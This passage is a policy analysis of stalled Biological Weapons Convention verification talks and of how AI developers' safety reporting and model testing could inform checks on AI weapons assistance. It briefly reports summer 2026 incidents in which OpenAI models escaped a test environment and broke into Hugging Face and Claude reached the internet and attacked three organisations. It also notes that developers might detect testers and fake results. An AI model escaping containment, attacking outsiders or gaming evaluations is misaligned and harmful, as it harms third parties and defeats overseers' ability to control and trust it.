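Several of these repeat work that government experts did in 1992 and 1993, and the 2001 protocol had detailed rules on all but the last. The new group could draw on that work and decide which old measures to reconsider. Some of it needs updating because laboratory methods have changed greatly. But the protocol failed mainly for political reasons, which another technical study would do little to address.

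A more promising idea is for governments to hold practice inspections with industry and send the results to the working group. The trials in the 1990s mostly tested whether a company could protect its secrets. New trials would be more informative if the hosts also hid something for the inspectors to find.

The new group would report to the eleventh review conference, expected in 2032, unless members called a special conference sooner. If that conference asked for a treaty, governments would still have to negotiate and ratify it. Meyer recognised this problem in August 2026 and suggested that the 2027 conference might carry out some decisions immediately.

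Members agree that the group should exist but have argued over its mandate. Some delegations say that no effective verification system can be voluntary. Others reply that voluntary measures could reinforce a core of binding rules. The second view is more convincing because a voluntary invitation to visit a laboratory can be informative, although a government with something to hide won't issue one. In August, the United States questioned the words "legally-binding", although the 2022 mandate contains them. It had earlier asked the group, in a working paper published by the United Nations, to make transparency one of its key recommendations.

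The other dispute is about which articles to verify. In February the United States proposed verifying only Article I, the main ban, and Article II, which requires countries to destroy existing weapons or convert them to peaceful use. Many delegations objected, for different reasons. Some pointed out that other articles also contain prohibitions. Article III, for instance, bans passing weapons to others, so a system limited to the first two articles could miss a government that armed an ally. Others wanted to verify "all provisions", including the right to trade and cooperation under Article X. A verification body might then have to rule on trade disputes, which exporting countries would be unlikely to accept.

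India wanted any system to apply to all members in an "equal and non-discriminatory manner". By the end of August, the Netherlands, which led the small group on verification, had found wording based on Article I that settled most of the remaining points about what the new group should discuss.

### Trade, money and the right to say no

CBW Events describes economic sanctions and refused export licences as probably the most difficult subject. Importing and exporting countries have barely changed their positions since the protocol talks. Importers still want to be able to challenge a refusal, while exporters insist on deciding for themselves.

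In August 2026 India and Norway brought the two sides together in a small room. According to the United Nations transcript of the final meeting, the United States, France, Australia, Italy and Germany were on one side, and Cuba, Iran, Belarus and China were on the other. They reached a provisional compromise, but it met objections as soon as India presented it to the full meeting. Under the text, the cooperation body "should" produce a factual report on assistance. The United States, supported by Germany, wanted "may", and Iran wanted "will". The difference matters because a compulsory report could become a regular list of complaints about export controls.

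The United States also objected to letting donors that are not states parties pay into the assistance fund, but did not clearly explain why. Every other delegation that spoke on this in the full meeting wanted a wider pool of donors. The Netherlands said it was unlikely to contribute if the European Union could not.

China's main concern in August was the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, a voluntary code of conduct for scientists. Members disagreed over how the text should refer to the guidelines, though none of the proposed verbs would oblige scientists or governments to do anything. An early draft had members "endorse" them, and China said it would accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge". Iran suggested "take note". The United States wanted to delete the reference, and Russia opposed the deletion.

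Members also disagree about whether the consensus rule should apply inside the new bodies, as Russia and a few others want. In the science body, this could let one government's expert hold up a report on, say, AI-designed viruses. Several delegations that favoured consensus reports accepted that a report could record the experts' different opinions, which would remove much of the danger. Members also dispute whether the yearly meeting of states parties may take decisions about the new bodies or must leave them to the review conference. If only the review conference can decide, a failure to agree could leave a body stuck for five years.

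Supporters of consensus argue that governments will respect only decisions they have accepted. A verification system that Russia, China or the United States had voted against would have a large gap. But consensus also gives each government a veto, and those with the strongest objections have the least reason to compromise. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) raises the question of how many delegates now defending consensus know what their own governments said about consensus when it halted the Ad Hoc Group.

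Before the August session, CBW Events named Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions. Iran mostly objects to the substance. It used the consensus rule to weaken the results of the 2016 and 2022 review conferences, and in December 2025 it repeatedly proposed amendments that no other delegation had supported in earlier discussions. Russia has relied more on procedure, according to CBW Events (2025). A week before the August session, ministers from the two countries agreed to cooperate more closely in international forums, including the BWC.

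By the end of that session, the United States had become a frequent objector too. Besides its positions on donors, the Tianjin guidelines and binding rules, it was the only delegation to oppose a compromise on how far the choice of scientific experts should reflect geography and gender. The European states mostly supported the package and led or joined several attempts at compromise, but they also rejected some proposals. Spain, for instance, refused to weaken a reference to gender balance.

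### The one-day meeting of December 2025

The consensus rule's effects have been clearest outside the Working Group, at the three-day meeting BWC members hold every December on matters such as the budget, membership and the ISU's annual report. Russia has objected since 2023 to the rules on how observers may take part. Without agreed rules of procedure, members can't discuss anything of substance.

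When 119 delegations gathered on 15 December 2025, Russia raised the same objection for the third year running. The chair, the Australian ambassador Clare Walsh, suspended the meeting for consultations, which were planned for 20 minutes but lasted 90. Members then agreed to deal only with procedure and closed the meeting that afternoon. About a dozen delegations spoke, and none explicitly supported Russia, according to CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025). Delegations submitted their undelivered speeches in writing.

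Accounts differ slightly on what Russia blocked. *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a post on Zanders's blog The Trench, says it was the agenda. The BWC's *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) records that members adopted the agenda but reached no consensus on the programme of work or the rules of procedure. The official report is more likely to be right.

The meeting did set the dates for 2026, so the Working Group could continue. Meyer used the empty conference room for informal talks over the next two days. Belgium's experts had already gone home, and Russia refused to let them follow the talks by webcast because they were informal.

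### The last scheduled session

The Working Group's tenth and last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with five days to finish the report. In a video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates to reach consensus that week, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. As of 7 December, the group had published no outcome. The yearly meeting of states parties was due to follow from 14 to 16 December.

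Bencini had warned in August that without an agreement the process "risks imploding" and members would be back where they were in 2021. As president of the conference that created the group, Bencini has a personal stake in its success, but the warning is plausible. CBW Events expects that many governments would refuse to pay for another four years of talks. Some delegates were already asking privately whether to work through the 1925 Geneva Protocol instead. Members could improve investigations of alleged attacks under the Protocol, and they would avoid the argument over Article X because the Protocol has no equivalent article. But it covers only the use of the weapons, so it would be a poor basis for checking laboratories.

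### The American proposal for AI verification

On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would bring countries together to enforce the BWC, using a new AI system for verification "that everyone can trust". This was a surprise because American governments had resisted verification proposals since 2001.

The passage took up less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech. The White House published no plan, and the United States did not submit a working paper on the idea to the Working Group that December. Instead, on the day of the shortened meeting of states parties, officials from four American government departments explained it at a lunchtime event. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, said AI could help to:

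- improve the CBMs, and help governments collect information and fill in the forms;
- flag research that might be a problem;
- monitor relevant supply chains;
- detect a biological incident early and work out who caused it;
- screen orders for synthetic DNA, so that people with bad intentions can't buy dangerous sequences.

DiNanno said AI might also "possibly support eventual verification measures", a much weaker claim than Trump's. In the last paragraph of the speech, DiNanno called for "new thinking" on verification but did not mention AI. Someone from a non-governmental organisation asked how the United States would prepare AI for verification, make sure it worked and keep people's confidence in it. According to Zanders, who attended, the speakers avoided the question.

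Zanders concludes that Trump had no specific system in mind. CBW Events was more impressed that an official as senior as DiNanno had come to Geneva. They can both be right, since a government can take an idea seriously before it has worked out the details. By August 2026 the American approach had become more modest. The United States and Germany held an event on "near-term, practical applications" of AI in carrying out the treaty, and on longer-term uses once the models are more mature and more data is available.

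### What AI could do with returns and open sources

Helping governments prepare their returns is the easiest of these uses. A language model could search scientific papers for institutes that work on dangerous microbes and give the official who fills in Form A a list of places to contact. This could save weeks of work for a country that has never filed, but the model would miss laboratories that publish nothing, and the official would still have to check the answers.

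AI could also do some of the reading that governments and the ISU don't do. A model could translate a country's returns, put them in order and flag a laboratory that had disappeared from Form A or answers that had stayed the same for ten years. Many of these findings would have innocent explanations, but somebody would know to ask about them.

Several analysts, including NTI and James Revill of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, responded to Trump's speech with broad outlines of how AI might support verification or help with CBM returns. One obvious use is checking returns against open sources, such as comparing Form A with research papers, patents, building permits and satellite images. A model might detect, for example, the mismatch that American officials see between Russia's returns and the renovation at Sergiyev Posad. Such checks would mainly help governments without large intelligence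 services, though they could not show what the new buildings were for.

Open sources would also give a distorted picture. Countries whose scientists publish freely and whose companies announce their plans would produce most of the material, and so probably most of the apparent discrepancies. North Korea, which publishes very little, would produce hardly any material. Some secret projects, like the CIA's copy of a Soviet bomb, would leave no public trace. An analyst would have to treat a lack of information as a reason for concern in some countries, which is as much a political judgement as a technical one.

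Winning members' trust would be harder than obtaining the technology. If an American company's model flagged a Russian laboratory, Russia would almost certainly dismiss the result, and the United States would probably do the same if a Chinese model flagged an American laboratory. To rely on a shared system, members would have to agree on the model, the data and who sees the results, and any of them could block the agreement under the consensus rule.

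Governments and universities are likely to be the first to analyse the public returns because they don't need anyone's permission. Governments can also read the restricted returns. If a model found a discrepancy, a government could ask about it under Article V, but it would have no right to send inspectors if the answer was unconvincing.

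## What AI developers and governments report today, compared with the biological reports

Governments do not yet send one another yearly reports about AI. The nearest counterparts to CBM returns are the reports that companies publish on their models or file with a regulator. In the United States, some companies also let the government test their strongest models before release. Most of these arrangements date from 2025 or 2026 and are still changing.

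### The Hiroshima reports

The scheme that on paper most resembles the CBMs is a questionnaire for companies. In 2023 the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, started the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, opened a reporting framework for the code in February 2025. The questions cover risk identification, information security, governance, safety research and several other subjects, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*. Weapons assistance is not one of the main headings, so a developer can discuss it at length under risk identification or barely mention it.

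Filing is voluntary. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* records 25 reports in the first round, and by the end of November 2026 the OECD had published another 35, from nine countries. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft filed in both rounds. No Chinese developer has filed in either, and Meta and xAI are not on the published list.

Many of the other filers have nothing to do with frontier models. They include RATP, which runs the Paris metro, and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea, which has filed twice. This is partly deliberate, as the OECD (2026) launched a second version of the framework in May to attract smaller organisations, with separate questions for those that only use AI models built by others. A school may learn something useful from answering these questions, much as ministries do from preparing a CBM return, but foreign governments learn nothing about weapons from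 its report.

At least 15 of the first 25 filers have filed again, a respectable rate for a voluntary scheme. Pledges have been less reliable. In May the OECD named 55 organisations that had promised to complete the new questionnaire, but six months later only about 20 of them had a report on the list. Mistral AI, a leading French developer, was among those without one. Some may just be late, since the OECD accepts reports at any time, but they had an incentive to file by 1 September, the cut-off for its next analysis.

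The OECD publishes every report in full and analysed the first round in a 2025 study, but it does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" the reports before publication. The study can therefore compare companies' descriptions of their precautions but can't establish whether the companies take them.

### Safety frameworks and California's law

The leading developers reveal much more about weapons assistance in two other kinds of document. A safety framework describes how a company looks for dangerous capabilities and what it will do if it finds them. A model report gives the results for a particular model, often including tests of how much information it can provide about biological and chemical weapons. Companies began publishing both voluntarily and decided for themselves which tests to run and how much to reveal.

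California has since made some of this compulsory through its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report, and large ones must also publish a safety framework, according to the National Law Review. The framework must cover how the company assesses catastrophic risks, uses outside evaluators and protects unreleased models from theft. The company must review it at least once a year and update it within 30 days of any material change, according to another National Law Review article.

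The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A state law can matter internationally because several of the world's leading AI developers are headquartered in California.

Developers also send two kinds of confidential report to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Normally every three months, large developers summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

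The incident rule may not cover attempts to get weapons assistance that are stopped before they cause harm. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) lists the "materialization of a catastrophic risk" among the events that developers must report. Suppose a user gets useful advice on growing a pathogen and the police make an arrest before anyone falls ill. The risk has arguably not materialised, so the developer might not have to report anything. A developer is even less likely to have to report a user whose requests the model refused. Information about both cases would be very useful for judging whether a ban was working.

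Unlike the ISU, the California office must by law review the incident reports it receives from developers (statute text, Counsel Stack). It may pass them to the state legislature, the governor and the federal government. It must also produce an annual report (Mayer Brown, 2025). The first is due in 2027, so there is no public count yet of reported incidents. The law exempts the incident reports from California's public records act, so the public can't request them (bill text, Sidley). The law does not give the office a right to test models.

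### The European code and the AI Office

The European Union has gone further with its AI Act, which sets binding rules on safety and transparency for companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them one way to show that they comply. The code's safety and security chapter applies only to developers of the most advanced models, who must assess risks that include help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They send their safety frameworks and a report on each of these models to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models.

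*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. The list includes no Chinese developers, nor does it include Meta, which announced in 2025 that it would not sign. The Commission reported 26 signatories at the start of August 2025, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). It has not explained why the list is now shorter.

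A company that doesn't sign the EU's code of practice must still obey the AI Act and show its compliance by other means, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Because the duty is compulsory and only the method is optional, the EU has avoided the BWC's long argument about whether members have to file reports.

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the European market and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Three weeks later it sent its first formal requests for information, with additional questions for developers of the most advanced models. It has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

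Two incidents from the summer led the AI Office to demand more information from OpenAI and Anthropic, after it judged the documents that the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations. In early December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, and formal investigations could open that month or in January, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

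Neither incident involved weapons assistance, but the procedure would be much the same if one did. An official read what the companies had written, found it lacked detail, and had the power to ask again. Under the BWC, nobody has the job of reviewing reports this way or the power to ask again.

The European system has its own weaknesses. The AI Act exempts research, and legal experts disagree about whether it covers incidents that happen before a model's release. This matters for weapons because a model may be most dangerous inside the company, before developers add safeguards. The AI Office's safety unit has only about 40 people, according to a New York Times article described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). That is ten times the ISU's staff, but the unit has to judge very complicated products.

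Three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers complained to EU leaders in November that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to develop the capacity to check claims about matters such as test results and computing power (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The AI Office has the legal right to check but may not yet have enough staff who know how.

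### American access before release

The US government has relied more on testing than on written reports. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models before release under voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic have taken part since 2024, and many other leading developers joined in May 2026, according to the James Madison Institute. CAISI's responsibilities include biosecurity and chemical weapons, so its testing is the US arrangement most relevant to a ban.

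President Trump ordered a second arrangement on 2 June 2026. The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

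The order covers a model only if the model passes a threshold in a classified test of its ability to carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. A model that was very good at virology but poor at hacking would not be covered. Officials with early access could still check covered models for biological risks, but the order does not require them to.

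The White House finished the framework in August but has not published it, so nobody outside the scheme knows exactly how it works. In October the government told Protect Democracy, a non-profit group that had sued for information, that it was withholding all 30 relevant records, including a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" (Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026)). According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), it remains unclear which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing their models with foreign governments. A ban on such sharing would be a serious obstacle to any international system of checks.

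It is also debatable how voluntary the scheme is. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two of Anthropic's models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public use. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing. The think tank consistently criticizes the administration, but after what happened to Anthropic, a company would have had reason to hesitate before refusing.

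The framework also leaves out open models, which anyone can download and run, and relies on cooperation that Chinese developers are unlikely to offer. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a lobbyist who said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for China's leading open models.

### Where AI reporting does better and where it repeats the faults

The table compares these schemes with CBM returns as they stood in early December 2026.

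| Scheme | Who files | Weapons assistance | Binding? | Who reads it | Who may check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM returns | Governments (113 in 2024) | Laboratories and programmes that could be relevant to biological weapons | Politically, but members disagree on what that means | A few governments | Nobody |
| Hiroshima reports | 35 organisations in 2026 | Optional, under risk identification | No | The OECD and the public | Nobody |
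| Safety frameworks and model reports | Leading developers | Often includes test results | Partly, under California law | The public | Outside testers, if the company invites them |
| Confidential SB 53 reports | Frontier developers, no public count | A named catastrophic risk | Yes | California's emergency office | The office reviews reports but can't test models |
| EU filings | Developers of the most advanced models; 22 companies have signed the safety chapter | A named risk | The Act is, the code is not | The AI Office | The AI Office |
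| US access before release | Developers that agree to take part | Within CAISI's remit, but not a criterion in the June order | Officially not | The US government | The US government |

AI reporting is already better than CBM reporting in several ways. Anyone can read every Hiroshima report and the leading developers' frameworks, while most CBM returns are restricted. California and the EU have each assigned an office to read what companies send. Reports of serious incidents reach the California office within about two weeks, but a disease outbreak in January may not appear in a CBM return until April of the following year. The EU can also punish companies that don't comply.

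American testers can prompt the model itself, an advantage no reader of a CBM return has had. The closest biological equivalent is probably the visits to Russian laboratories in the early 1990s.

These reports share some faults of the biological ones, however. Developers and governments choose what to include in nearly all of them, and companies have commercial reasons to make their precautions sound good. Chinese developers are missing from every scheme with a public list of participants. The reports go to different offices in different formats, so nobody can easily compare a company's answers in Brussels with its answers in California. The Hiroshima framework would be the natural place for a common format, but it has no separate section on weapons assistance.

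The largest omission is governments' own use of AI. All these schemes deal with companies, and the EU's AI Act does not apply to military or national security uses. A government could use AI to design a biological weapon without having to report it, even if the companies it hosts published excellent safety reports. A ban between states would presumably forbid that kind of work before anything else. The CBMs at least cover governments' defence programmes.

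Governments do not exchange the results of these schemes either. American officials may know a good deal about what Claude can do in biology, but that does not reassure China. The EU could learn from its AI Office that a model had dangerous abilities, and Brazil and India might never hear about it. Finland and Norway have led a proposal for an international body to monitor AI safety, which 20 other countries have signed and the EU supports. Such a body could collect and compare reports, but it does not exist yet.

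### An illustrative AI return

The AI return below adapts the CBM forms to illustrate what governments could exchange. No government has agreed to file one.

| CBM form | AI version | How well it translates |
|---|---|---|
| A, part 1: research centres and laboratories | Frontier developers, their large data centres and their most capable models | Partly |
| A, part 2: biodefence programmes | Work to measure or prevent AI weapons assistance, including military work | Partly |
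| B: outbreaks | Serious attempts at misuse, failures of safeguards and stolen models | Poorly |
| C: publication of results | Published safety tests, and rules on what researchers should withhold | Fairly well |
| E: laws | Laws and regulations on AI weapons assistance | Well |
| F: past programmes | Past use of AI in weapons work, and older models known to give dangerous help | Poorly |
| G: vaccine factories | Suppliers of specialised AI tools for biology | Partly |

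Suppose the imaginary country with the measles vaccine factory also has one frontier AI developer. In early 2027 the foreign ministry official starts preparing an AI return for 2026.

**Facilities.** The official can list the company's headquarters and data centres fairly easily. Models are harder to list than laboratories because they have no fixed address. A model is a set of files that the company can copy, and it may run on rented computers in several other countries. If the company has let the public download it, copies could be anywhere. Governments would have to agree on who reports what. The developer's home country could report the model, and the host countries could report the data centres. This might count some things twice but would leave fewer gaps.

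A high-containment laboratory changes little from one year to the next, so a return about the previous year is still useful. The company's return for 2026 would be less useful, because by April 2027 the company might have replaced every model it was offering at the start of 2026.

**Defensive programmes.** To find out whether a model would help someone make a weapon, testers have to try to get that help from it. They may use a version without safeguards, to see what the model could do if a user got past them. A suspicious foreign reader could mistake these tests for weapons research and would have no simple way to tell the difference. The CIA's copy of a Soviet bomb raised the same problem.

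The official could describe the programme's purpose, budget and oversight while leaving out testers' questions and the answers they got. An attacker could learn from the full results which models to use. Most governments run their own biological defence programmes, but much of the testing of AI takes place inside companies, so the official would again depend on companies for information they might not want to hand over.

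Form B, which covers unusual disease outbreaks, is the hardest to adapt to AI. Other countries can often detect an outbreak without help from the affected country's government, because people fall ill, travel and visit doctors. If a model gives a user dangerous advice, the only record may be in the company's logs. If the user ran a downloaded copy at home, there may be no record that any company or government can see.

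Doctors know roughly how many cases of a disease to expect, so they can tell when a number is unusual. AI developers have no such baseline for attempted misuse. A developer with a strict filter might block 10,000 biology questions in a year, nearly all from students and researchers, while a careless one blocks 50. A reader comparing the two figures would think the stricter developer had the bigger problem. A few serious cases, described in a sentence or two each, would be more useful to report than a total of blocked requests.

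A yearly form is also too slow for reporting incidents. If governments had relied on one for the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, they would not have read about it until April 2027. California's 15-day rule is a better model, and the yearly form could then summarise the year.

**Laws.** The official can copy this part almost directly from Form E of the CBM return. The country would list its rules on AI developers, any law against helping someone make a weapon, and the agency that enforces them. The United States would have to decide whether to include SB 53, a state law, and whether to mention a federal framework that it refuses to publish. A list of titles also wouldn't show whether anyone enforces the laws, which is an old complaint about Form E.

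**Past work.** Governments use Form F to report past weapons programmes, on the assumption that a government can end a programme and destroy its stocks. A similar form would suit a military project that once used AI to design a weapon, though governments would be as reluctant to admit to one as the Soviet Union was to admit to its biological weapons programme. It would work badly for AI models. If a company released a downloadable model in 2025 and later discovered that it gave dangerous help, people could still be using the model, and the company could not recall the copies.

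Governments would need to set a threshold for an AI version of Form G, as they did when they negotiated the protocol's list of sites. Vaccine factories are large and few, but a university team might build a specialised tool for designing proteins, and a big country could have hundreds of such teams. A threshold based on model size could miss the tools that matter most, because a small specialised model may be more useful for a particular biological task than a large general one.

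Despite these problems, the return would give foreign governments some information they can't get now, particularly about testing programmes and serious incidents. Its parts could follow different schedules. Governments could report their laws yearly, while developers' governments could update the list of models whenever a company released an important one.

### Why counting returns would mislead

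BWC officials usually measure the success of the CBMs by how many countries file them. In 2024, 113 of about 189 countries did, or 60 per cent. This measure would be nearly useless for AI because so few countries have frontier developers.

The Center for American Progress names eight companies in its description of the field. It puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly in the lead, and adds Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. The other six are American if Google DeepMind, which is based in London, is counted with its American owner. The list is incomplete but good enough for a rough calculation.

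Participation is the number of countries that file divided by the number that could. Coverage is the share of the relevant activity that takes place in the countries that file. Each country has a weight, and coverage is the total weight of the countries that filed divided by the total for all countries. In the table below, a country's weight is how many of the eight companies it has.

| Who files an AI return | Participation | Coverage |
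|---|---|---|
| 113 countries, without the United States and China | 60% | 0% |
| Every country except the United States and China | 99% | 0% |
| Every country except the United States | 99% | 25% |
| Every country except China | 99% | 75% |
| Only the United States and China | 1% | 100% |

If another 74 countries joined the 113 in the first row, participation would far exceed any level the BWC has reached, but coverage would still be zero. A single return from the United States would then add more coverage than the other 187 combined.

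The existing schemes already show this effect. The number of Hiroshima reports rose from 25 to 35 between the two rounds, but none of the newcomers that the OECD names is one of the eight companies. Only four of the eight are among the 22 signatories to the safety chapter of the EU code, although those four include all three leaders.

The coverage figure depends heavily on the choice of weights. Counting companies treats Nvidia and OpenAI as equally important, which is hard to defend for weapons assistance. If only the three leaders counted, the United States would have all the weight and China none. That would also be misleading, because a weaker model without safeguards may give an attacker more help than a stronger one that refuses. Several of the best Chinese models are open, so users can change or remove any safeguards. Publishing two or three coverage figures would probably be best,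 for instance one based on the most capable models and another on the most capable models that anyone can download.

The weights would also need to be updated regularly. Capabilities that only three companies have today may be cheap and common in a few years, which would make other countries matter more. Some already matter for other reasons: a country without a frontier developer may host large data centres, or have laboratories where someone could act on a model's advice. Its laws and incident reports would be worth reading even if its return added nothing to the coverage figure.

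Because AI development is concentrated in a few countries, a small number of governments could bring an AI scheme close to full coverage. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, make a similar argument about computing power: the more concentrated it is, the fewer governments a system of checks depends on. The ISU has spent years helping dozens of small countries file their first CBM return, but for AI, a few months of successful diplomacy in Washington and Beijing would achieve more than training other governments.

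It also makes the scheme fragile. Other countries lose very little if a small country stops filing CBM returns, but they might reasonably decide that AI returns were pointless if the United States refused to file them.

Even if all the right governments filed returns, that would not show that the returns were complete. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes checking what a country has declared from making sure that it has no undeclared activity. An AI return could give inspectors a starting point for checking declared activity, but it would help little in ruling out undeclared activity.

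## Whether a ban on AI weapons assistance would be easier to check

An inspector checking a ban on AI weapons assistance would have some advantages that biological weapons inspectors never had. Few companies train the most capable models, their computing sites are large, and two teams can run the same test on the same model. These advantages mostly help an inspector find out what a model can do, and are much less useful for finding out whether anyone has used it to work on a weapon.

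### Finding the sites

There would be far fewer sites to watch for frontier AI than for biology. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips and several months, which few organisations can afford. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) write in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites can reliably detect data centres, mainly from their cooling equipment, if they draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

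An inspector could therefore hope to list nearly every place where somebody could train a new frontier model. A biological inspector could not list every place where somebody could grow a weapons agent because, as an article in War on the Rocks points out, a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents.

Nobody has a complete list of AI sites yet. Epoch AI, a research group, used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate sites that hold 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, but knowing who owns a chip isn't enough to locate it. Of the rest, Chinese owners hold about 1.1 million, and a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners holds 3.4 million. Epoch looked only for large sites, so governments with inspectors and spies could find more. But Koopmanschap and Barten expect the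 search for hidden chips to become hopeless if much smaller amounts of computing are enough to break an agreement.

A small amount of computing may already be enough for weapons assistance. A company needs an enormous site to train a frontier model, but one person can get answers from an existing model with very little computing.

*Dual Use Deception* (2024), CISAC's summary of work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, attributes the difficulty of controlling some dual-use technologies to a tension between detecting violations and disclosing too much. Two features of a technology matter most: how easily outsiders can distinguish military from civilian use, and how deeply civilian industry depends on it. AI chips are easy to recognise, but a chip that helps to design a weapon looks the same as one that helps to design a medicine, and much civilian industry now uses such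 chips. So an inspector would have to look at a lot of lawful work to find any forbidden work.

### Testing the same model twice

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine its answers. Two teams that put the same questions to the same weights should get very similar results, so American and Chinese testers could each question a model and compare what they found. An inspector could also record a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and use it a year later to confirm that the model had not changed. Biological inspectors have nothing like this, since a host can clean a fermenter before they arrive.

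Testing a model also reduces the problem of judging purpose, because a model that gives detailed help with a weapon is dangerous whatever its developer intends. But an inspector would learn less from a pass than from a failure, because a model that refuses or gets the answer wrong may still give dangerous help if it is asked more skilfully or if a user later finds a way round its safeguards. Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of testing models is at an early stage, so inspectors might be unable to establish important facts about a model even with full and secure access.

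The inspector also has to know that the tested model is the one people use. Testing the public version is not enough because, as Baker and colleagues note, a dishonest developer might recognise the testers by their questions or internet addresses and fake the results. A better method is confidential computing, in which a chip runs only software that both sides have approved and keeps each side's data hidden from the other. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and OpenMined. But the protection probably would not stop a determined government. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of this and related technology.

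### Copies, updates and company records

Microbes multiply, but a stolen strain still needs a laboratory and skilled staff, whereas a model's weights need only storage and can be copied perfectly. An inspector could watch a company delete a dangerous model but could not show that no other copy existed. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep weights inside a data centre and then monitoring the data centre closely. That could work for a future model if the security was in place from the start, but not for a model that people have already downloaded.

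Models also change much faster than laboratories, so visits as rare as the protocol's would be of little use. A finding would apply only to one version of a model with one set of safeguards, and a developer can change its filters overnight. Inspectors would have to test every important release or be stationed at the company more or less permanently. The second arrangement has a precedent in nuclear power, where the American regulator has kept resident inspectors at every US plant since 1978 (Scher, 2026, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*).

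Companies hold most of the evidence. In 2023 firms built 51 notable AI models and governments built two, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The Soviet government ran its own weapons programme and knew what it was hiding, but a government that hosts an AI developer may not know what users have asked the model. Any record of those requests would be in the company's logs, along with the private conversations of millions of people who have no interest in weapons. A government would need a law to make the company open those logs to foreigners, and many users would object.

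The test material is sensitive too. Sharing the questions and answers widely may teach somebody how to build a weapon, and a developer that sees them can train its model to pass. Confidential computing could hide the questions from the developer and the weights from the testers, and release only a "pass" or "fail". The developer would then have less reason to fear theft by the testers, because one word can't carry much information. But two rival governments would still have to agree on the questions beforehand, and each government's suggestions might reveal which weapons it considers practical.

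### What the six layers would observe

Baker and colleagues have written the most detailed plan for checking an international agreement on AI. They adapted a framework from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, and divide the job into four checks:

- Did each declared use of AI chips really happen as described?
- Do the declared models, data and code follow the rules?
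- Are known data centres also doing undeclared work?
- Are there any hidden data centres?

Only the second check, in which inspectors would test whether a model gives dangerous help, deals with weapons assistance. The other three are meant to make sure inspectors test every model they should.

A cheat will choose the violation that inspectors are least likely to catch, so the system is about as good as its weakest check. Suppose there are four checks. Three would each catch 90 per cent of the violations they cover, but the fourth would catch only 30 per cent of hidden data centres. The average detection rate is 75 per cent, but a sensible cheat would build a hidden data centre and face about a 30 per cent chance of being caught.

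The plan has six "layers", each of which could in principle do all four checks on its own. Baker and colleagues wanted to cover many possible rules, so the last column of the table applies their descriptions to weapons assistance specifically.

| Layer | What it would observe | How ready it was in 2025 | Could it reveal weapons assistance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | The code, data and models that a chip runs | Probably too easy to hack | Yes, together with tests of the model |
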